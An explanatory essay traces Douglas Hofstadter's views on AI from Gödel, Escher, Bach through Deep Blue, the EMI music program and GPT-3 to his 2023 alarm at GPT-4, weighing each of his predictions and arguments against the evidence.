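# Douglas Hofstadter's fear of AI, from the trivialized mind to the eclipse of humanity

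## What Hofstadter expected of thinking machines, 1979 to 1997

Douglas Hofstadter is an American cognitive scientist and a professor at Indiana University whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach: an Eternal Golden Braid* (1979) won the Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction. The book, usually shortened to GEB, is about how a self can arise from matter, and it drew many young readers into artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that think. For decades Hofstadter feared that simple mechanisms would reproduce what people value most in the mind and so show it to be shallow (the trivialization fear). In 2023 he said publicly that machines might soon far surpass humans and leave them insignificant or even extinct (the eclipse fear), and that his core beliefs were collapsing. How much of a change this was depends on what he believed at the start. His early beliefs were quite definite,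 and he stated some of them as predictions.

### A self out of lifeless matter

Several things led Hofstadter to his question. His youngest sister, Molly, had brain damage, and when his parents bought a book about the brain, he was struck that a physical object in the head is responsible for everything people think of as themselves, he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter* (2023). At fourteen or fifteen he read *Gödel's Proof*, Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman's popular account of a theorem in mathematical logic. He also learned to program, and in the mid-1960s he wrote a program that produced random sentences by picking a path through a network of grammatical rules and filling each slot with a random noun, verb or adverb. Some of the results were long and funny, a few sounded fairly meaningful, and he wondered what separated them from the sentences he made up himself. He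 concluded that words have meaning when they track things in the world, coherently and over a long time, which the words in his program did not do.

Hofstadter based his model of a self on Gödel's theorem. His first draft of the book, from 1973, was titled *Gödel's Theorem and the Human Brain*. The theorem's history begins with a paradox of Bertrand Russell's about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. If this set does not contain itself, it must, and if it does, it cannot. To keep such paradoxes out of mathematics, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead built the system of *Principia Mathematica*, a fixed stock of symbols with fixed rules for deriving one formula from another, and they designed the rules to prevent self-reference. Around 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that the system's formulas could still refer to themselves, roughly as follows.

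1. Give every symbol of the system a number. If the symbols of a formula have the numbers a, b and c, give the whole formula the number 2^a × 3^b × 5^c, and carry on through the primes for longer ones. A number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from its number.
2. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number by the same method. "x is the number of a proof of formula number y" is then a plain arithmetical relation between x and y, and one can write it down in the system itself.
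3. Construct a formula, G, to the effect that no number is the number of a proof of formula g, and arrange matters so that g is the number of G.

G is a statement about whole numbers that, through the code, also means "I am not provable in this system". If G had a proof, it would be false. So as long as the system proves only truths, G has no proof and is therefore true.

Hofstadter found it magical that self-reference appeared in a system Russell had built to keep it out. It reminded him of the brain, which at one level is molecules reacting chemically and at another has a model of itself and a feeling of being conscious. He called a system that comes to represent itself a strange loop, and he takes such loops to be the basis of an "I".

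This analogy makes it plausible that a self could arise in material with nothing selflike about it, since nothing in the rules of *Principia Mathematica* looks self-referential either. But it gives hardly any guidance on how much machinery a self requires. Gödel's construction works in any consistent system with a little logic, addition and multiplication, so self-reference alone seems to require little machinery. If a mind needs something as elaborate as a brain, it must be for some other reason.

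### Possible in principle, and centuries away

Hofstadter never doubted that machines could think. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis under him, records his position in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. He told her that the "enemy" were philosophers such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, who by his account thought AI was impossible. He thought they had missed the simple point that a brain is matter that obeys physical law, and that a computer can in theory simulate any such thing, if necessary at the level of neurons and neurotransmitters.

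He was just as sure that nobody would do it soon. The computers he grew up with were extraordinarily rigid. The slightest typing error ruined a program, and a program that did run might still not do what its author wanted. He told Kim that AI was the art of getting such rigid systems to act as if they were fluid. He expected that hundreds of years would pass before anything even approached the human mind, and then only from below. He "never imagined" that machines might overtake people. A saying of the time, from the mathematician Jack Schwartz, was that human-like AI was one hundred Nobel prizes away.

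Hofstadter's long timescale rested on a belief, which he spelled out some years after GEB, that real intelligence needs a system about as complex as a brain, whatever its material. This report calls that belief the complexity premise. He could imagine thought, emotion and an inner light in silicon as easily as in proteins and nucleic acids, provided the system shared the brain's degree of complexity and general kind of abstract architecture. He did not expect full human intelligence to come out of "something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain".

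The complexity premise does not follow from the argument against Searle and Dreyfus. If a computer can simulate a brain neuron by neuron, then brain-like complexity is *enough* for intelligence. The premise is that nothing much simpler would be enough, and the physical nature of the brain does not settle whether that is true. Hofstadter more or less concedes this when he writes that he has "always run on faith" here. The premise therefore needs other evidence, and the obvious place to look is the record of what simple machines have been able to do.

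Near the end of GEB, Hofstadter listed ten questions about AI and speculated on the answer to each. One question was whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no. There might be programs that could beat anyone, but they would not be only chess programs. They would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Another speculation helps to explain this one. Hofstadter suggested that a thinking computer might well be slow at adding, because the hardware's fast arithmetic need not be available at the level of its concepts, just as people cannot do sums at the speed of their neurons. If chess mastery also sits at the level of concepts, a machine that has it will have many other mental traits too, perhaps including boredom.

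He was more heated about music. He expected programs to write beautiful music eventually, but not soon. Music is a language of emotions, he argued, and until programs have emotions as complex as ours, they can produce only shallow imitations of the syntax of earlier music. He had heard people suggest that a mass-produced, twenty-dollar mail-order "music box" might soon produce the pieces Chopin or Bach would have written had they lived longer. He called the idea "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". A program that composed as they did, he wrote, would have to wander the world on its own, fight its way through life and feel every moment of it. Hofstadter later counted this passage among the most important parts of the book and said he would have staked his life on it.

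In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter wrote that he did not know whether programs would ever be more intelligent than people, and he doubted that the idea even made sense. The fear that AI would eclipse humanity has no real place in the book.

### Chess, the first prediction to fail

Hofstadter had reasons for his speculation about chess. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted a computer world champion within ten years, but by the mid-1970s, when Hofstadter was writing, the best programs still played like good amateurs. Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a chess champion and professor of psychology, could explain why, having written at length on how strong players differ from programs. Experiments showed that experts decide on a move mainly by quickly recognizing patterns. They see a configuration of pieces as a certain kind of position, which calls for a certain kind of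 strategy. Programs did not do this. Hearst concluded, and persuaded Hofstadter, that no program would reach the level of the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognize abstract concepts.

The argument assumes that programs can reach the top of chess only in the way people do. The experiments were about how people get there, and no experiment on human players could show that there is no other way.

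The other way was look-ahead search, one of the purest cases of brute force, meaning very many fast, simple steps and no insight into the problem. Each legal move leads to a new position and each reply leads to another, so the possibilities branch like a tree. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, followed the branches for six or more steps, according to an account from *The Atlantic* reproduced in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013). A fast formula, called an evaluation function, scored how good each position was. In the standard method, the program then works back up the tree, taking the lowest score among the branches when the opponent is to move and the highest when it is to move itself, and plays the move with the best result.

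A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking six steps ahead means examining 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Every further step multiplies the total by 35, so a machine a thousand times faster would look only about two steps further ahead. Programs can safely skip branches that cannot affect the choice, which at best doubles the depth for about the same work. In the 1970s one could reasonably think that hardware would never keep up with this growth. But hardware speed was also growing exponentially, and it continued to do so. By early 1996 Deep Blue could evaluate 100 million positions a second, and Science Musings' *Deeper Blue handicaps the match* (1997) reported that the version for the rematch could evaluate twice as many. At that rate, 1.8 billion positions take nine seconds.

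Garry Kasparov, the world champion, won the 1996 match. The two sides were level after four games, with one win each and two draws, and Kasparov won the last two. In May 1997 he lost the six-game rematch, resigning the final game after 19 moves.

Other experts also misjudged computer chess. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that only the year before he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. But McDermott was wrong about the date, while Hofstadter was wrong about the kind of machine, which was a worse mistake for his purposes. Simon's prediction was off by thirty years, but he was right that a chess program could reach that level. Even before the rematch, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, judged Hofstadter's speculation "thoroughly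 disproved". Deep Blue could only generate a next move of extraordinary quality. It could not learn or abstract, and it could not have said what checkmate is or whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

Davis also thought the 1996 match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. A large theme of GEB is the power to step outside a system and consider it from above, and Kasparov had won this way, by working out where the machine was weak and steering the games there. Davis added that even if some later program won at chess without that ability, a reasoner who can abstract would still be immeasurably more creative and adaptive than one who cannot. That may well be true, but chess no longer supported the claim after Kasparov lost the rematch in 1997.

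In February 1996, when Deep Blue had taken the opening game of the first match, Hofstadter called this a "watershed event" that had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. He said he had once thought that chess required thought, and now he saw that it did not. One can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping wings. He later made the point more calmly in print. Machines had long ago outdone people at calculating the digits of π, he wrote, and this hurt nobody's dignity. People learned that calculation is more mechanical than they had realized. To him, Deep Blue had shown the same about chess, and he remained convinced that human intelligence is profound and mysterious.

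As a piece of logic this is in order. The failed prediction rested on two beliefs together:

- Real intelligence needs a system about as complex as a brain.
- Chess at the highest level needs real intelligence.

Deep Blue showed that Hofstadter's belief about chess and his complexity premise could not both be true, but not which one was false. He gave up the belief about chess and kept the premise. Deep Blue could not answer the elementary questions on Davis's list, which was an independent reason to deny that it was intelligent, so Hofstadter's choice was not merely an excuse.

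In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett dismissed as pathetic the complaint that machines don't play chess the way human beings do, or don't really play it at all. This seems to apply only partly to Hofstadter, who accepted that machines play chess. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in a passage that Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes. He complained that we learn nothing from the machine about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. He was closer to his old opponent Searle, who told The Spokesman-Review in 1996 that chess is mathematically "a trivial game" because the players have perfect information about it. Searle thought that no program would ever amount to a mind, so he could give the same reply whatever a program did next. But Hofstadter believed that some machine would someday really think, and he needed there to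 be things that only such a machine could do.

If Hofstadter kept reclassifying skills as mechanical whenever simple machines mastered them, he could keep his premise that real intelligence requires complexity, but the premise would rule out less each time. In 1979 it could be tested, because it implied that no program that only played chess would become champion and that no music box would compose great music. After enough reclassifications, no skill would be left whose mastery by a simple machine could count against the premise, and nobody could recognize "real intelligence" by what it does.

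The move also gets more painful with use. It is comfortable to conclude that producing the digits of π "is more mechanical than we had realized," and Hofstadter found the same conclusion bearable about chess. Reaching it about a Chopin mazurka is what he feared as trivialization.

He also seems to have been more troubled about chess than he sounded. In 2014 he admitted to a group of Google engineers that his speculation about chess had been "dead wrong", and by Mitchell's account the rapid improvement of chess programs in the 1980s and 1990s first made him doubt that AI was far off. When he listed for Kim the events that had brought down his system of beliefs, Kasparov's defeat came first. This is hard to reconcile with "so what?" unless one distinguishes the nature of thought, about which he held that Deep Blue revealed nothing, from his own ability to judge what a simple machine could do.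 He had been confident about chess and had the support of an expert and experiments, whereas his speculation about music rested mainly on his own ear.

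## The music program EMI and the fear that the mind is simple, 1995 to 2014

In the spring of 1995, before Deep Blue first played Kasparov, Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin that gave him reason to doubt his ear. It was in a book by David Cope, a composer who taught at the University of California at Santa Cruz, and Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI (pronounced "Emmy"), had composed it. Hofstadter felt certain that nobody could fool him about Chopin. He recalls in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he knew all fifty or sixty of the real mazurkas and had played them dozens of times.

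He sight-read the piece again and again, with growing confusion. It had a few glitches, and he might not have believed it was a lost work of Chopin's, but he would easily have believed it was by a graduate student who loved Chopin. It was new, slightly nostalgic and a little Polish, and it seemed to express something. He had written in GEB that a program would have to live and feel before it could compose like this, but EMI had never heard a note. He called Cope to ask how it worked.

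### Chop up and reassemble

Cope had started on the program in the early 1980s, when he was stuck on a commissioned opera. Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, reports that Cope wanted software that would write in his own style, so that he could object to the result and do something else. He then found he could not say what his style was, and turned to extracting style from scores.

In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter reduces EMI's method to chopping up a composer's pieces and reassembling the fragments under two constraints.

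- **Local flow:** each voice must move from fragment to fragment much as it does in the source pieces.
- **Global position:** a fragment must come at a similar place in the new piece as it did in the old one.

He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle. A solver checks that a piece's shape fits its neighbours and that the part of the picture printed on it makes sense there. Neither check is very impressive alone, but together they are powerful.

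A toy example shows why EMI needs both. Here are two invented melodies in the same key, cut at the beats:

| | Beat 1 | Beat 2 | Beat 3 | Beat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melody A | C D | E F | D B | C |
| Melody B | G F | E C | D G | C |

A new melody can start with C D from melody A. C D originally led to an E, so any fragment that begins on E can follow it, such as E C from melody B. E C led to a D, so D B from melody A can come next, followed by the closing C. The result, C D E C D B C, is in neither source, yet every fragment leads to the same note as it did originally. With two choices at each of the first three beats, there are eight possible melodies, six of them new. But local flow alone would also allow C D in place of the closing C, since both begin on C, and the melody could then continue forever. The constraint on position prevents this, because C D opened its melody and only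 a fragment that closed a melody can go on the fourth beat.

*David Cope and Experiments in Musical Intelligence* (da Silva, 2003) describes in detail the working program, which is far more elaborate. It labels each group of notes by its function (statement, preparation, extension, antecedent or consequent), using the tension of the intervals, their place in the bar and the length of the notes. Rules limit which label may follow which. An antecedent, for instance, may lead only to an extension or a consequent. The program also searches for "signatures", patterns of one to eight melodic intervals that appear in more than one work by the same composer. Recombining single beats gives the best results but could break up signatures, which are usually longer than a beat, so EMI keeps them whole.

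The matching can be quite abstract. In Cope's living room, Hofstadter listened to EMI's "Prokofiev" sonata and heard a falling eight-note figure in the middle of the keyboard, then high up, then a few notes lower, then deep in the bass. It struck him as full of Prokofiev's impishness. According to Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?*, the program had apparently found a different motive that occurred four times with the same timing and pitch shifts, and rebuilt the pattern with other notes.

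People also do much of the work. The user picks pieces that resemble one another, puts them in one key, evens out the note values, removes the trills and other ornaments, and adds ornaments back by hand at the end. None of this sounded radically new to Hofstadter, or even very promising. He says he would have given EMI little or no attention if he had only read about its design without hearing its music.

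### What listeners could hear

Hofstadter took EMI on a lecture tour and tested his audiences. He usually had them listen to a few short two-voice pieces, told them that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI in Bach's style, and asked for a vote. About two thirds usually picked out the real Bach, and Hofstadter adds that those who got it wrong were by no means always the less sophisticated listeners.

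If the audience chose between two pieces, and each listener either heard the difference or guessed at random, then a two-thirds correct vote implies that a third of them heard it. The other two thirds guessed, and half of those guessed right. By this rough estimate, most listeners could not tell Bach from EMI, although some could.

He also played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, he played the Chopin first, and nearly all the composition and theory faculty thought the EMI piece was the Chopin. Kala Pierson, a student who had made the same mistake, wrote to him that the audience gasped and then felt "delighted horror" when he gave the answer. Another listener had thought the second piece, EMI's, was "clearly the genuine Chopin" and praised its lyrical melody and its natural, balanced form.

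Nearly all of the Eastman faculty were wrong. If they had been unable to tell the pieces apart, about half should have been right, so they probably heard a difference and misread it. Perhaps EMI's mazurka, assembled from what recurs in Chopin, was more typical of him than the little-known piece he wrote. The test used only one pair of mazurkas, and another pair might have come out differently. But the result counts against the idea that trained musicians can hear whether there is a soul behind a piece, and Hofstadter had believed something similar about himself.

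A contest at the University of Oregon in October 1997 also included a human imitator. Steve Larson, who taught music theory there, wrote a two-part invention in the style of Bach. His wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, played it along with one by Bach and one by EMI, and Hofstadter presided. The audience decided that Larson's piece was the computer's and that EMI's was by Bach. Later accounts contain small errors. Garcia wrongly affiliates Hofstadter with the University of Oregon. The mailing-list post *Silicon Bach* (1998), which reproduces George Johnson's report for *The New York Times*, adds that the audience took the real Bach for the computer's work. Johnson does not report this, and it would mean that the audience attributed two pieces to the computer and none to Larson. There are six ways to match three pieces to three composers, so an audience guessing blindly would have reached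 the same verdict one time in six. The result is therefore weak evidence, though Larson found it "very disconcerting".

Cope built a more careful version called the Game. It mixes little-known, average pieces by people with pieces by EMI, so that neither side has the advantage of a masterpiece, and listeners who recognize a piece must disqualify themselves. In *I'll be Bach*, Blagojević (2025) explains that about six right out of twelve suggests the listener cannot tell the difference, while a score above eight or below four counts against the imitation. By that standard, EMI failed the Eastman vote because the audience guessed wrong too often. Single scores also mean little, since someone tossing a coin for each piece would score below four or above eight about one time in seven.

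All these tests used short pieces. In Johnson's report Hofstadter says that three seconds of EMI sound like Bach to him, but that twenty or thirty seconds do not make sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. The tests therefore support the modest claim that by the late 1990s a program with no experience of anything could write short pieces that many musicians took for the work of great composers. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, had predicted something like this in 1958, as Sullivan (1997) points out in *Music*, and had expected it within ten years.

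### From simple to shallow

Hofstadter already believed that people are machines, so EMI could not upset him on that score. What troubled him was that music he had always taken as "direct soul-to-soul messages" might come from mechanisms "thousands if not millions of times simpler" than the biological machinery behind a soul. In his gloomier moods, Hofstadter writes, he drew three conclusions:

1. Chopin is a lot shallower than he had ever thought.
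2. Music is a lot shallower than he had ever thought.
3. The human mind is a lot shallower than he had ever thought.

The first conclusion comes from an inference Hofstadter had made since childhood. Chopin's music moved him to the core, and he took this as evidence that a deeply feeling person had written it. The inference holds only if nothing else could write music with the same effect. If EMI can write piece after piece that moves him as Chopin's music does, the inference fails, and Chopin might have been "merely a tremendously fluent artisan". EMI could therefore remove Hofstadter's reason for thinking Chopin deep, but that would not be a reason to think Chopin shallow. Similarly, a good actor can weep without grief, which makes tears poor evidence of grief, but it does not follow that widows feel none.

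The second conclusion is better supported if EMI's music really is as good as it seems. "Music" here means whatever in the notes moves listeners. If recombined patterns are enough to move them, then Hofstadter was wrong about what moving music requires.

The third requires much more. Hofstadter imagines a handful of chips bypassing the brain's 100 billion neurons and producing the most powerful art of all time. Even those chips would bypass the brain only for art. In an essay that Blagojević quotes, he wonders whether a chess champion's skill draws on his whole life, including his failed romances and fear of death, or sits in some small region that a surgeon could cut out and keep playing chess in a jar. The same question applies to composing. If the skill is separable, EMI would show that composing takes less of the mind than Hofstadter believed, and the rest of the mind would be as deep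 as before. He had dealt with chess this way, but doing the same with music would be far harder for him, because he had thought of music as the innermost part of the human spirit and the last thing that AI would reach.

Blagojević objects to the word "deep" because Hofstadter recognizes no difference in kind between people and machines. The depth whose loss he laments can then only be a degree of complexity, which seems a strange thing to grieve over. I think the objection is right about complexity but misses part of his grief. His account of the third conclusion ends with a long list of things EMI has no experience of, among them struggling, aging, hoping and loving. A program a million times more complicated that still lacked those experiences would presumably have hurt him too. He worried both that great music might need only a simple mechanism and that it might need no experience of life,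 and he tended not to separate the two worries.

Hofstadter himself replied that EMI depends on earlier composers and does not generate a style, though he took little comfort in this. A gramophone is also a very simple device that produces moving music, and nobody thinks less of Chopin for it, because the music on the record is his. EMI is more than a gramophone, but a fair comparison between its machinery and Chopin's brain has to count the mazurkas in its database, which that brain produced. Cope answered that people work the same way. He said in UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?* that composers rarely invent new sounds and mostly make new combinations of what they have heard. This worried Hofstadter, who asked how much of music is "riffs". Still, Chopin had to arrive at his style without any Chopin mazurkas to recombine, and the listening tests are no evidence that EMI could have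 done so.

In 1996 Hofstadter also suspected that programs like EMI lacked a "motivating core" that comes from human emotion and desire. If so, listeners should be able to hear the lack. Style may have layers, so that a program could capture a composer's trademarks but miss the essence. Some evidence supports this. Linda Burman-Hall, who played the solo part in EMI's Mozart concerto, found EMI weaker with less predictable composers such as Bach's son Carl Philipp Emanuel, in whom she heard "second thoughts" and remorse. Cope conceded that EMI made "beautiful music but maybe not profound music". But the Eastman faculty should have been able to hear the deeper layers, and Hofstadter was unsure whether shallow and deep style differ at all. There is also the danger, which he had encountered with chess, that people will call any layer shallow once a program masters it.

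Cope did not share Hofstadter's premises. "Creativity is simple; consciousness, intelligence, those are hard," he told Garcia. He could cheerfully accept something like Hofstadter's second conclusion and deny the third. He also did not believe that music communicates anything. He told da Silva in an interview that music moves him somewhat as fog drifting in from the ocean does, with no intention to move him. For someone who hears music this way, EMI takes nothing away. Hofstadter's loss depends on his belief that a piece of music is a message from somebody, and listening tests cannot determine whether that is the right way to hear it.

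He also imagined computers producing new Bach and Chopin masterpieces faster than water pours over Niagara, to universal applause. The streaming service Deezer now receives tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, but so far they have won little applause. They account for only a small share of its streams, and by Deezer's count most of those streams are fraudulent. These figures are a poor measure of what people would enjoy, however, since Deezer labels such tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

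### Kurzweil, and a talk at Google

In the autumn of 1997, Hofstadter, then a visiting professor at Stanford, organized five public symposia on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. The fourth was about EMI, and Stanford Channel's *Musical Composition Part 4* records a two-hour concert at which the audience voted on unlabelled pieces by people and by the program. He soon took up the larger question of superintelligent machines, holding symposia on their prospect at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

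These were a response to the work of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer who predicted a "Singularity", in which self-improving AI quickly reaches and then exceeds human intelligence. Kurzweil argued mainly from the exponential growth of computer hardware. Hofstadter invited him to speak. Hofstadter strongly doubted the idea, but it still frightened him. Melanie Mitchell recalled in 2022 that Hofstadter did not think the Singularity would happen, but kept saying that he did not want it to happen in his children's lifetime.

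He was still saying so in May 2014, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped lead Google's work on machine intelligence, arranged for him to meet some of the company's AI researchers. Mitchell (2019) describes the meeting in the prologue to *Artificial Intelligence*, titled "Terrified". She took Hofstadter's words from an interview with him afterwards, and she vouches for their content and tone. About twenty engineers attended, and several said that reading GEB when young had drawn them into the field. Hofstadter told them, "I am terrified. Terrified." He described his failed prediction about chess and his encounter with EMI, which he had hated and now called the "most quintessential example" of his fears about AI. He then discussed Google's own projects, including self-driving cars, translation and computer-generated art, and its embrace of Kurzweil. He said that Kurzweil's followers might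 have the timescale wrong, but that they might also be right, and computers would be smarter than people before anyone noticed. "We will be relics. We will be left in the dust." He finished by calling it horrifying that people were "rushing ahead blindly and deliriously".

The Google engineers looked mystified, even embarrassed. What Hofstadter said was old news to them and did not frighten them. Several expected general human-level AI within thirty years, largely through deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Hofstadter had seen a similar reaction in the 1990s, when hardly anyone at his lectures on EMI seemed threatened by the program. Mitchell was confused for a different reason. She had thought that human-level AI would not come within a century and had found Kurzweil's books largely ridiculous. Now people she respected were taking such forecasts seriously, some with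 hope and Hofstadter with dread, and she wondered whether she had underestimated the field.

She explains Hofstadter's terror as a fear that intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would prove too easy to produce, and that what he valued most in humanity was a "bag of tricks". In her account, he did not fear AI becoming too smart, too malicious or too useful. She cites his remark to her after the meeting that if a small chip could trivialize minds like Chopin's and Bach's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. He had long believed this, since Metanexus had printed almost the same sentence about twelve years earlier.

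This explains only half of what he said at Google, though. People become relics when machines surpass them, whether or not the machines are simple. The diagnosis also does not explain his concern about timing. If he had feared only that the mind is a bag of tricks, it would hardly matter whether somebody proved it in 2030 or in 2500. The date matters a great deal if he feared that machines would leave his children in the dust.

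Hofstadter's fear that the mind is simple worsened his fear that machines would surpass people. The two fears are distinct, since a machine as intricate as a brain could surpass people without making the mind look shallow. But he had felt safe from Kurzweil's timetable largely because he assumed that a mind required a brain's complexity, and nobody was close to building anything that intricate. The less machinery a mind needed, the sooner ordinary progress in hardware would supply it.

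## From criticism of GPT-3 to alarm at GPT-4, 2018 to 2023

In print, Hofstadter sounded far calmer about Google's projects than he had in front of its engineers. In January 2018 he published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in *The Atlantic*, about the company's translation service, which by then used deep learning. *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) reproduces one of his test sentences, about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". In French the possessive agrees with the thing owned, so both cars are *sa voiture*, and a translator has to add something to show whose is whose. Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which Hofstadter said missed the whole point. He also warned against the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. People find it hard not to assume that software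 fluent with words knows what the words mean.

Hofstadter expected machines to translate novels and jokes well only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are. He believed, or at least fervently hoped, that this was "still extremely far away". In a passage that a reader quotes beneath Victor Mair's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), he added that if human translators ever became relics, his respect for the human mind would be "profoundly shaken". The essay therefore contains the fear he had expressed at Google, but treats the threat as more distant.

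The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit agreed that the translations were often poor but disagreed that good ones required a humanlike method. In *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), he compares Hofstadter's complaint to saying that an aeroplane does not fly because it does not flap its wings. Hofstadter had made the same comparison about chess. Shallit points out that he can translate a passage about war without having been in one. That is true, but he can presumably draw on his own experience of fear, which Google Translate lacks. His better point is that Hofstadter had described only how he himself translates, which does not show that there is no other way. Hearst's argument about chess players had the same flaw.

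### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

Hofstadter's next target, OpenAI's large language model (LLM) GPT-3, was harder to dismiss because it wrote fluent prose on almost any subject. He discussed it in June 2022 in an article for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He began by admitting that neural networks now drove cars, predicted how proteins fold and composed in the styles of famous composers, none of which he had expected or wished to see in his lifetime. Some people he considered insightful thought that artificial consciousness was close. He disagreed, and to explain why, he described questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3.

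They asked when somebody had moved the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. When they swapped the two and asked about Egypt's second trip across the bridge, it gave an exact date, October 13, 2017. It also put the number of cumulus clouds in a mile-high vase at about 1,500.

Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He inferred that there were no concepts behind its words, only a huge amount of absorbed text. When that text contained nothing relevant, the system babbled without realizing it. He thought most users never noticed this, because they asked questions whose answers were already in public text.

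Hofstadter thought that a network that could also see, hear and act might eventually form flexible concepts and recognize absurd questions, but he wrote that this "still wouldn't amount to consciousness". A conscious system would have to know its own behaviour, strengths and weaknesses as well as people know theirs. He thought this self-knowledge, which he called a strange loop, was at least decades away, but he asked readers not to hold him to that estimate.

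GPT-3 did fail, but its failure does not establish that it was unable to tell sense from nonsense. A student may bluff through a nonsensical exam question because exam questions usually make sense. Similarly, GPT-3 had been trained to continue text in a likely way, and it might have distinguished sense from nonsense if the text had required it.

People had looked into this two years earlier. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a prompt (the text a user gives the model to continue) in which Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote that the AI replies "yo be real" to nonsense.

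GPT-3 began to reject such questions when two examples of nonsense were added to the prompt. After the *Economist* essay, a user on the forum LessWrong tried a similar prompt, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski tested Hofstadter's own questions for *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022). His slides, hosted by the National Academies, show that GPT-3 again dated the bridge's second trip across Egypt when the prompt described it only as a highly intelligent question-answering bot. It answered "Nonsense" when the prompt added that it would give that reply to nonsensical questions.

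A rough calculation shows why adding one sentence to the prompt can matter so much. Suppose that one question in ten thousand is nonsense, and that wording like that of the bridge question is a hundred times as common in nonsense questions as in sensible ones. The chance that the bridge question is nonsense is then only about 1 percent, and a system that predicts text will probably answer as if the question made sense. If the prompt suggests that half the questions are nonsense, the same wording raises the chance to 99 percent, with no change in the system's knowledge of bridges.

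So Hofstadter could not infer from the silly answers that GPT-3 was unable to recognize silliness, but the new answers do not establish that it had concepts either. When a prompt mentions that some questions are nonsense, GPT-3 may be able to pick them out by a crude cue, such as how rarely "Egypt" follows "transported". Ernest Davis, who had reviewed GEB's predictions in the 1990s, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) therefore allowed it three replies: an answer, "I don't know" and "yo be real". GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, a sensible question whose answer is no. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that it did better than chance on a small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

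Hofstadter's claim about babbling also partly holds up. When he and Bender asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. In Sejnowski's run without the extra instruction, which *a really good paper* (2023) quotes, it answered 10 hours and 33 minutes. GPT-3 produced what looked like a settled false belief about the record, but it had no such belief.

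Within six months, users reported that ChatGPT handled the *Economist* questions without any special prompt. Subtler nonsense remained a problem for much longer. Arena describes a 2026 benchmark by Peter Gostev with 100 questions that use real technical terms in incoherent ways. Models clearly rejected between 2 and 91 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, GPT-5.4 rejected 48 percent, and letting models reason for longer did not reliably help. The ability seems to depend heavily on how a company trains its model. Nonsense questions are therefore a poor test of whether a model has concepts, since a capable model may accept a false premise because its training rewarded it for answering.

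In June 2022 Hofstadter was also discussing models like GPT-3 by email with several researchers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) reports that Hofstadter was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but that he said, more than the other critics did, that he was terrified of how powerful its successors would become.

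### The interview of June 2023

By the time Hofstadter's interview with Kim appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and Hofstadter had stopped calling such systems hollow. He still judged meaning by his old test, whether words track the world coherently. The new chatbots' words largely did, and he felt that he had to "start assigning meaning to the symbols that they're using". Meaning, he continued, implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knows where we are on it.

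He did not think the tracking was perfect. He had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. But such nonsense was becoming rarer. His standard for meaning had not changed since the 1960s, and the two Channel records suggest why GPT-3 could fail it in 2022 and GPT-4 could largely pass it a year later.

Even if an LLM tracks only what people have written about the world, that is not a strong objection to saying its symbols have meaning, because most people know Egypt only through words and pictures too. The next step, from meaning to ideas, is much weaker. A pocket calculator's symbols track arithmetic more consistently than any person's do, but hardly anyone thinks it has ideas. Gödel's formulas have meaning because they match facts about numbers, but *Principia Mathematica* does not think about numbers. To have ideas, a system presumably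 also needs to do something with its symbols, such as combine them flexibly in new situations. GPT-4 may well do that, but then the evidence that it has ideas would be its flexibility rather than tracking alone.

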